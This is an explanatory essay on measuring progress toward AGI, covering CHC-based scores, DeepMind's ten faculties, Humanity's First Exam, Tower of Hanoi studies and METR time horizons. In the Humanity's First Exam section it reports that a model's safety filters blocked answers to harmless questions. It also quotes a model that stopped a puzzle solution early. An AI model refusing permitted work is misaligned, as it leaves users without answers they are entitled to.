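A more basic objection is that CHC theory describes how people differ from one another. Factor analysis can only find abilities on which people vary, so the theory may leave out what nearly everyone can do, a gap that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo found in IQ tests. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, so a factor analysis of models like these would also miss what may be their most important weakness.

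The correlations in the theory may also differ in machines. Processing speed belongs in a human battery partly because people who react quickly tend to reason somewhat better. But the same model will answer sooner on faster chips without reasoning any better. Measurement invariance clearly fails here, because the same speed score has different implications for a person and a model. Speed still counts for as much of the AGI score as reasoning does.

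Hendrycks and colleagues justify using the theory by pointing out that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence and that CHC is the best-supported account of human abilities. This is a good reason to start from CHC, but its support in people is not evidence that it holds in machines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a similar framework from Google DeepMind, is more cautious, accepting that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines and that machines probably have processes people lack.

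The objection is much weaker if the theory is only a checklist. A school inspector can use a list of subjects to make sure an inspection is complete without assuming that schools that teach physics well also teach history well. Similarly, a machine that can't remember, see or reason falls short of a well-educated adult, whatever the correlations between those abilities in machines. An existing list also makes it harder to cheat. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with fixing its ten areas in advance, so that a developer can't declare success on whichever subset its system happens to be good at. The paper separates this choice of areas from later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests, which the theory's long record of evidence doesn't cover.

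When a person does well on a few tests of a broad ability, psychologists can expect them to do well on other tests of it, because they know how people's scores are correlated. The checklist can't justify the same inference about machines, which would require studying how machines' scores are correlated.

### General factors across AI models

Several researchers have treated each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Burnell and colleagues were the first to do so, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The comprehension factor correlated strongly with model size (0.70).

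Later studies found a single dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), used 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 of them had results on all five main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

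| Sample | Benchmarks | Variance the main factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| People, for comparison | various | 40–60% |
| 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| The same 19 models, with the trend over time removed | 5 | 77% |
| 8 models from March 2023 to March 2024 | 4 | 92% |
| 4 models from September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on the method and on how similar the benchmarks are. Still, the general factor looks at least as strong in models as in people, so a language model's score on one standard text benchmark is usually a good guide to its scores on the others.

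However, the cause could be mundane. Newer phones tend to have better cameras, screens and battery life, but no "general phone quality" inside the phone produces all three. Newer language models also tend to be larger and have more training data, which improves most of their scores at once. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each of the five main benchmarks. A strong factor remained after removing this trend, so release date isn't the whole explanation, but models released at the same time also differ greatly in size and in how much their developers spent on them.

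Ilić and Gignac thought their factor might be so strong partly because the benchmarks were similar. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence because it hadn't been shown to extend to spatial tests, and preferred the term artificial general *achievement* because the benchmarks mostly reward acquired knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* similarly concludes from its own 75% figure that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

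Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and then weakened as companies began to train models specifically for reasoning. The main evidence is the fall from 92% to 64%, but the second figure comes from four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the largest factor would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random, and usually much more. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, the factor's share on the four benchmarks stayed above 90%. Specialisation may well be increasing but, as Krakauer partly acknowledges, these data don't establish it.

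Once the general factor is removed, competition mathematics correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlates with programming. CHC theory would put both kinds of mathematics under the same broad ability. With only 19 models, this is weak evidence, and some of the negative correlations that Krakauer reports are unavoidable. All five benchmarks share the general factor about equally, so after removing it, what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. This forces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found. The grouping itself still suggests that the broad abilities of machines may not match those of people.

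Even conclusive evidence of a general factor would not show that any model had reached AGI. Krakauer suggests that a claim to be approaching AGI should be a claim about how strongly benchmark scores are correlated. But a general factor describes how scores vary together across a population, not how capable any member of it is. Five-year-olds' test scores show a general factor, although five-year-olds lack the abilities of well-educated adults. A thousand identical copies of a superintelligence would show no general factor, because their scores would not vary.

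### What a score of 100% would show

Requiring a score of 100% for AGI is too strict. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the framework, not simply someone with a college degree. One of their sample questions is to find the value of $k$ that makes the integral of $kxe^{-2x}$ from zero to infinity equal to 1. Plenty of well-educated adults have forgotten how to do that, and others couldn't describe the role of the Guardian Council in Iran. A machine with similar gaps would score below 100% while matching many of the well-educated adults in the definition.

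Full marks would be much stronger evidence than a pass on any of the earlier tests. The machine would have to learn and remember new material, follow a film, hold a spoken conversation and avoid making up facts, as well as solve the sorts of puzzles found in IQ tests. Someone who accepts the definition, and trusts that the graders used fresh and varied questions, would have good reason to call such a machine an AGI.

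A high score would not mean that the machine could do most people's jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that their score directly predicts automation, and they list an AI that makes human labour obsolete as a separate milestone. Reynolds gives an example from law. A high score may show that a model answers legal questions well, but a law firm uses a product built on that model, with its own search tools and lawyers checking the output. The firm has to test the whole system on its own cases. Most of the framework's tasks are also short, whereas a job can require someone to pursue the same goal for months.

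The standard is a well-educated adult, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't give an overall score for any sample of such adults. It is therefore unclear how many of them would get 100%, or whether a typical one would get 95% or 75%.

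## Google DeepMind's ten faculties and comparison with a human sample

One way to fill this gap is to give people the same tests as the machine and see where its scores fall among theirs. Researchers at Google DeepMind have worked on this idea since 2023, when *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues) defined several levels of AGI by human percentiles. In March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* added a list of ten mental faculties and a procedure for testing them.

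### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues rate a system on performance (how well it does a task) and generality (how many tasks it does that well). A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They thought this level came closest to most earlier definitions of AGI. An "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional AGI" the 99th, while a superintelligence outperforms every human. The chatbots of September 2023 were only "Emerging AGI" because, although they wrote short essays competently, they were still poor at mathematics and at getting facts right.

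The comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, which matters for specialised tasks. Most adults can't translate Finnish into Japanese, so a system that managed a few clumsy sentences would beat the median adult. It would still do worse than the median adult who knows both languages.

The meaning of "most cognitive tasks" is less clear. Morris and colleagues declined to name a percentage. They expected it to be very high but below 100%, since we consider people generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven too. But they also wrote that a tester can show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A system that passed 95% of the tasks might meet the first standard and fail the second. The sensible compromise is to ignore failures on obscure tasks and count those on ordinary ones, but this requires deciding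 which tasks are ordinary.

The 2023 paper contained no test. Morris and colleagues wanted one built from tasks that people value in real life, to which testers would keep adding, and they warned that tests from psychology might lack construct validity for machines. The 2026 framework starts from psychology, even though Morris and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, worked on both.

### Ten faculties and three stages

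The first eight faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* are basic, and the last two are composites that use several of the others together.

| Faculty | Example of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Counting the objects in a picture |
| Generation | Speaking clearly, or operating a computer |
| Attention | Ignoring distractions while still noticing a sudden change |
| Learning | Picking up a skill by watching somebody else |
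| Memory | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, and holding back a habitual response |
| Problem solving | Finding a solution that works in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Interpreting a social situation and responding appropriately |

Processing speed, which makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, is not one of the ten faculties. Ryan Burnell, the framework's lead researcher, and his team would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

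In Google DeepMind's procedure, testers first give the system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty. The tasks vary in format and difficulty, and an independent organisation has checked them. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people. This sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high school diploma. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

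This sample is quite different from the skilled adults Google DeepMind used for comparison in 2023. The memory faculty, for instance, includes medical and legal knowledge, which most adults have never studied. Fewer than one adult in a hundred is a doctor, so a system could outperform 99% of a representative sample on medical questions and still score lower than a typical doctor.

### A profile instead of a pass mark

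Burnell's team did not set a score at which a system becomes AGI. They expect AI systems' strengths and weaknesses to be far more uneven than a typical person's, which a single score would not show. For example, a system with a good average could still be very poor at planning, and an employer would want to know that.

Burnell's team discusses three possible profiles. A system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but this result would still need "further scrutiny" because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. The team also considered requiring the system to match the best score in the sample on every faculty. This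 would be a somewhat stricter test, but the margin of error for a maximum is hard to estimate.

### How many people are above the median on all ten?

The second profile sounds like a modest requirement, since half of the sample is above the median on any one faculty. But very few people are above it on all ten. If the faculties were independent, the proportion would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1024},$$

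or about one person in a thousand.

People's mental abilities are in fact positively correlated, which makes it more common to be good at everything. Suppose a person's score on faculty $j$ is

$$x_j=\frac{g+e_j}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $g$ is a general factor, $e_j$ is specific to that faculty, and all eleven quantities are independent and follow the same normal distribution, centred on zero. Every pair of faculties then has a correlation of 0.5. The person is above the median on faculty $j$ if $g+e_j$ is positive, which is the same as saying that $e_j$ is greater than $-g$. They are therefore above the median on all ten if $-g$ is smaller than every one of the ten $e_j$.

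Because the normal distribution is symmetric, $-g$ follows the same distribution as the others. The eleven values are therefore independent draws from one distribution, and each is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance that $-g$ is the smallest is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.7, only about one person in six would be above the median on all ten. If the correlations were 0.5, a typical person's weakest faculty would be at around the 14th percentile, and ten adults in eleven would have significant cognitive weaknesses by the description of the first profile.

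That makes the bar too strict to be a requirement for general intelligence. Someone who is terrible at remembering faces but fine at everything else still has general intelligence, and it would be odd to deny it to a machine with the same profile. Morris and colleagues gave much the same reason for not requiring a system to pass every task.

But there is a good case for requiring the human median on every faculty if the question is whether a machine can do what people can do collectively. A firm can avoid most individual weaknesses by hiring one person who plans well and another who gets on with clients. A single AI system that is supposed to stand in for any of these people has to be at least decent at everything they do. By this standard, the median may even be lenient, since people usually don't take jobs that depend on their worst ability.

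The calculation also shows that percentiles on separate faculties are a poor guide to how a system compares with a whole person. Burnell's team say that a system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but under the same assumptions, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would equal or beat only one person in eleven on all ten. Another one in eleven would beat it on all ten, and the other nine would be better on some faculties and worse on others.

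If scores on the ten faculties have correlations of 0.5 with one another, only about one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten, so a sample of a few thousand would almost certainly include no such person. A machine that reached it would be much more evenly gifted than any participant, but it might still be worse at every profession than a specialist in it.

### Tools, systems and real work

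A cognitive profile depends on what its tests measure, and tools can change that. If a system can search the web, a question about a historical event no longer tests its memory. Burnell's team would at least give the human participants the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but testers would then be comparing how well people and machines use a search engine instead of their memory. The team concludes that testers have to decide about tools separately for each test.

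Google DeepMind chose to test the whole system, including its instructions, built-in tools and any other models it calls, rather than the model alone. Companies often don't disclose how these parts fit together, and a model without its tools may behave quite differently from the product people use. The drawback is that a system's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the instructions and tools around the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* compares this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Testing the system still seems right for a claim about what AI can do, as long as the testers report the harness. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied by more than 37 points depending on the harness.

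The most serious gap is that nobody yet knows how well faculty scores predict real work. Burnell's team acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate plausible connections, such as those between poor planning and trouble with long projects, or between weak social cognition and bad negotiating. Evidence from people isn't enough, since abilities that go together in people may not do so in machines. A company still has to test a system on the job itself, like the law firm in Reynolds's example.

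### The hackathon

DeepMind didn't have good tests for five of its ten faculties. To get some, it held a public contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Entrants built tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition and tried them on leading models. The prizes announced in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

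One result of the contest was Optimizer Benchmark, a test of executive functions. Its creator describes the contest in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026). The contest was based on the premise that existing benchmarks don't separate recall from reasoning. New tests help with that, but they provide only the first stage of DeepMind's procedure. The announcement asked entrants to run models, not to recruit people. Without a human sample, a test can rank models but can't show what percentile of human performance any of them reaches.

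### Humanity's First Exam

A system may do well on average and still occasionally get a very easy question wrong, which a percentile can easily hide. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), including several members of the same team, tested how often this happens. The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions for experts.

The exam has 544 questions, and more than half include an image. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill.

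Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on each model. They then estimated how likely a model was to get a whole family right if it answered each of the four questions four times, sixteen answers in all. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers out of six on question $j$, the score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

Each fraction is the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct. A single mistake in a model's 24 answers lowers its score for the family to 5/15, or 33%, and three mistakes on the same question lower it to zero.

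| | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| People (original questions only) | 90.8% | not measured |

Kelly and colleagues emphasise the difference between the two columns. It matters to anyone who wants to automate a process with many steps, because small errors compound. At an error rate of 2% per step, about a third of twenty-step jobs fail.

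The results don't show that models are less reliable than people, though. Four people answered each original question once, with pen and paper and no time limit, and got 90.8% right. The exam's rule requires all sixteen answers to be right, so people can't score higher under it than they would on a single answer. If the variants are as hard as the originals, people would get at most about 91%, slightly below GPT-6.2 Astra. If their mistakes on the four questions in a family were also independent, they would get at most 68%.

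The selection of questions also favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least three of its four human raters solved it and at least one of five models from spring 2026 failed it at least once. People scored 80.3% on the initial 315 originals. The exam therefore represents only questions that people mostly got right and recent models sometimes got wrong, not easy questions in general. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo criticised this way of choosing items, comparing it to designing CAPTCHAs. DeepMind is continuing with it. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the company is offering $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise for everyday questions that today's models still get wrong, in a contest that runs until 15 December.

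### Different mistakes

The exam is better evidence of how models differ from people than of which are better. Measurement invariance fails here too, because across 19 types of question, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

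About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, and more reasoning didn't help much with this. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its sixteen-answer score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, much as Claude did with Adu's flower.

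Random slips explain only about half of the lost points. The rest came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Some of these failures were specific to one version of a question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while all 18 together made only 11 mistakes on the other three. Finding a weakness like that requires asking several versions of a question rather than repeating one.

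Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points because Anthropic's safety filters blocked its answers to harmless questions. Kelly and colleagues count the blocked answers as failures, which is fair when judging a product but understates what the model can do.

### Minimal AGI

Legg's standard for AGI is less demanding than reaching the human median on all ten faculties. He has long described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and he now calls a system that meets this standard "minimal AGI". On 25 November 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

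As Morris and colleagues pointed out, Legg's definition of minimal AGI doesn't specify which tasks or which people it refers to. Counting mugs is something people can typically do, and if a single failure on such a task ruled out minimal AGI, none of the 18 models in Humanity's First Exam would qualify. But people miscount mugs too, so a fairer reading would allow a machine about as many failures on ordinary tasks as a typical person has, even if the failures are different. DeepMind's profile could help determine whether Legg's forecast comes true, but only if he first specifies how low a system may score on its weakest faculty.

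## Tower of Hanoi and memory span: tasks that can be made longer

A test with fixed questions stops being useful once every good model answers nearly all of them. Psychologists also have tasks that become harder just by being made longer. A tester can always add another digit to a list to be remembered, or another disk to the stack in the Tower of Hanoi.

### Digit span

In a digit span test, a person sees or hears digits one at a time and then repeats them in order. The lists get longer until the person fails. Most adults can repeat seven digits, give or take two, and about five in reverse order. Psychologists use the forward version to measure short-term memory, which holds information for a few seconds, and the backward version to measure working memory, which also lets us manipulate that information. Digit span is a standard part of IQ tests.

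The forward version is easy for language models. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The people averaged 6.88 digits, while every model repeated lists of up to twenty without error. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that even much weaker models could repeat almost any list of fifty.

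Repeating a long string of digits isn't very impressive for a language model, because the digits stay in its input while it answers. The task is more like copying a phone number from a piece of paper than remembering one. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that scores obtained this way don't measure a model's memory capacity.

Reversing a list takes more than copying it, and many models are surprisingly bad at it. Hou and colleagues tested 54 open-weight models, some of them tiny. On average, the models correctly repeated 75% of nine-digit lists, compared with 33% for people, but correctly reversed only 61% of three-digit lists, compared with 96% for people. Someone who could usually repeat nine digits would hardly ever fail to reverse three, so repeating a long list is much better evidence of good working memory in a person than in a model.

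Models also make different mistakes than people do. When Wang and colleagues told models to imitate people's limited memory, 87% of the models' wrong answers still had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's wrong answers.

### N-back

In the n-back task, letters appear one at a time, and the person has to decide whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. In a 2-back task, the last T in K, T, R, T is a match. The last R in R, K, T, R is not a match, but it is tempting to call it one because an R appeared three places earlier. Psychologists use the task to study how people keep updating what they hold in mind. Most people can manage 2-back but find 3-back hard.

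GPT-3.5 also did well at 1-back and badly at 3-back. Gong and colleagues concluded in 2024 that its working memory could hold about three items, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that models might score poorly because they misunderstood the task. They asked each model to name the earlier letter it was comparing with the current one. On 2-back, the weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the right letter 9% of the time because it nearly always named the letter one place back. Gemma 2 27B started correctly but drifted towards 1-back as its own mistakes accumulated in the conversation. If a person made Qwen's mistakes, we would explain the instructions again before drawing conclusions about their memory.

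The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time on 2-back. On 10-back it was right 57% of the time, and 72% after seeing worked examples of all the easier versions, which is far beyond what people can do.

Wang and colleagues report that newer models are close to perfect on letters up to 3-back. But *M³Eval* (2026) replaced the letters with scenes and actions in videos, and the best model, GPT-5.4, did far worse than people. The models got worse when more kinds of item were added, but not when they had to look further back. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 fairly small models. Removing information about the irrelevant letters improved their performance in 42 of 43 cases. These models apparently fail because other items interfere, not because they have forgotten the right one.

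### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Psychologists use the puzzle to study planning, because the solver often has to move a disk away from where it will end up. They usually give people three to five disks, and many people make unnecessary moves even with so few.

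The standard solution is recursive, meaning that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it. To move *n* disks to the third peg:

1. Move the top *n* − 1 disks to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
3. Move the other *n* − 1 disks on top of it.

The first and last steps are the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the solver keeps applying the procedure until there is only one disk to move. There is no shorter solution, because the largest disk can't reach the third peg until all the others are on the middle one. If $M(n)$ is the minimum number of moves, then

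$$M(n)=2M(n-1)+1 \quad\text{and}\quad M(1)=1,\quad\text{so}\quad M(n)=2^n-1.$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the work. At one move a second, ten disks take about 17 minutes and twenty take about 12 days.

If every move is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect run is $p$ multiplied by itself once for each move, or $p^{\,2^n-1}$. Very small error rates therefore matter a great deal:

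| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect run at 99% accuracy per move | Accuracy per move needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97.8% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 99.93% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically zero | 99.99993% |

A model that was 99% accurate on each move would usually solve five disks but rarely solve eight. On a graph of success against the number of disks, this would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move had not changed.

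### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a collapse that looked much like this. They tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version of R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. These are all reasoning models, now far behind the best. For comparison, they also ran Claude with its reasoning turned off and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering.

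Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. A solution could be longer than necessary, but one illegal move made it fail.

Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. R1, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles with eight disks and none with nine disks. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but the models failed on large ones with or without it.

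Shojaee and colleagues thought this showed a basic limitation in the models' reasoning, partly because the first mistake came so early. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks, within the first hundred or so of 1,023. The models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they began to fail completely, although they had plenty of room left to write more. Including the recursive algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

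Early mistakes are expected because the chance of error compounds with each move. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, half of its attempts will go wrong by move 69, however long the full solution is. Giving the model the algorithm also wouldn't help if it already knew the algorithm and was making slips in carrying it out.

But a constant error rate doesn't explain all the results. A model that usually went wrong around move 40 or 50 would err on at least 2% of its moves, and at that rate it would solve only about half of the five-disk puzzles, but Claude solved nearly all of them. So the models probably made more errors per move on the larger puzzles, even near the beginning.

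### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. It was written largely by Claude Opus and argued that the collapse was mostly due to Apple's experimental design.

Lawsen's first objection was that the full list of moves may not fit within a model's output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for twelve disks but not thirteen. Lawsen conceded that most models collapsed with far fewer disks, but suggested that they were choosing to stop early. In someone else's replication, one model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

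Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first errors came long before the models ran out of tokens, and dropped puzzles with more than twelve disks from the revised paper. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested the puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, so running out of tokens wasn't the main problem there either. Some answers may be incomplete because the model stopped early, but that can't explain an illegal move at move 40.

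Lawsen was clearly right about another puzzle, River Crossing. Actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple had counted the models' answers at those sizes as failures. The revised paper leaves those sizes out. The mistake doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi, and even in River Crossing the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

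The three-pair result also shows that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude could make a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but typically went wrong by about the fourth move in River Crossing. A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires the solver to try different combinations of passengers. Shojaee and colleagues add that the models had probably seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

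Lawsen's last objection was that models could solve much larger puzzles by writing a program. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always produced a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. There were only a few trials, but the result isn't surprising. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data. They compare the models to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand in an exam because software can do them.

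We would say that a person who wrote a program to solve the puzzle knew how to solve it, so the models' failure to list the moves correctly doesn't show that they lacked the method. But a model that remembers a famous program might not have been able to work out the method for itself.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes an experiment that helps separate knowing the method from carrying it out. The prompt gave a simple rule for finding every move, and the ten disks had random labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased, in a pattern that fits a gradual build-up of small random errors. Newer models may have the same problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles and also reports a sharp collapse on long solutions.

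### A million moves without a mistake

If models fail at longer tasks because errors build up, one remedy is to catch each error before the next move. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering.

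The system asks the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure to follow. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies with the move and the new position, which go into the next prompt.

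For each move, the system collects answers until one has three more votes than any other. It discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's reasoning has often gone wrong in them. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

Suppose each vote is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with. If an answer needs a lead of $k$ votes to win, the correct one wins with probability

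$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

When $p$ is 99.9%, a single answer per move gives almost no chance of completing a million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of a perfect run to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%.

Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run, one move took 18 votes because the model repeatedly read a stack upside down, treating the bottom disk as the top one.

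As the number of disks increased, the models' error rate per move stayed about the same when they saw only the current position. This suggests that a single move isn't much harder with ten disks than with five. The error rate in Apple's experiment may have risen because a model that has to write the whole solution at once must work with an ever longer record of what it has already written.

### Reliability on a known procedure

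Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (working out how to solve a problem) from execution (carrying out the solution). They tested only execution and put the procedure in the prompt. A few lines of ordinary code can carry out the same procedure in seconds, and programs could do this decades before language models existed. A perfect run therefore can't be a sufficient test of general intelligence. The harness was also responsible for much of this run's success, since GPT-4.1 mini on its own would almost certainly have failed.

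General intelligence doesn't require the ability to write out a long solution either. Shojaee and colleagues didn't give their puzzles to people, so there is no human baseline. Most people who had to write down 1,023 moves, with no disks to look at and no second attempt, would probably make a mistake. We would assume they had lost their place rather than conclude that they lacked general intelligence.

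Reliability still matters for AGI on any definition that requires a system to do people's jobs. But people usually make some mistakes in a long job, and they finish it by noticing and fixing them. A test that fails a solution for one illegal move gives no credit for correcting an error.

A system that could work out for itself how to divide up a job would be more impressive. Meyerson and colleagues tried this on a small scale with multiplication. Copies of the model proposed ways to split each problem, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and combined the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But multiplication also has a known procedure, and most long jobs don't. They also have no natural unit like a move, so comparing their lengths requires another measure, such as how long they take a skilled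 person.

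## Time horizons: task length measured in human working time

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed defining AGI relative to a length of time. A system is a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do them. Since *t* can be anything from seconds to years, the definition gives a series of thresholds instead of one. A one-minute AGI would only have to beat experts who have time for little more than reading the question. With one month, or about 167 working hours, the experts can learn a new field and change their minds partway through. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) recount in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that Ngo wrote that a one-month AGI would have to be better than people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries.

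Ngo's definition still needs a set of tasks and a way to score them. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, supplied both. Like Ngo, they measured a task's length by how long humans take to do it, but they covered a much narrower range of tasks, focusing on software. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of software task that it completes half the time.

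### How METR measures a horizon

The first suite had 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six were tiny steps in a programmer's work that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 came from a collection called HCAST and take between a minute and 30 hours. In one, which takes about an hour, the model is given examples of converted data files and must work out the conversion rules and write a program that applies them. The other seven were eight-hour research problems in machine learning. A program scores every task.

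METR then paid professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they could. The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average and generally got the same instructions and tools as the models. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the two harder sets, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale on which every doubling counts equally. METR's researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

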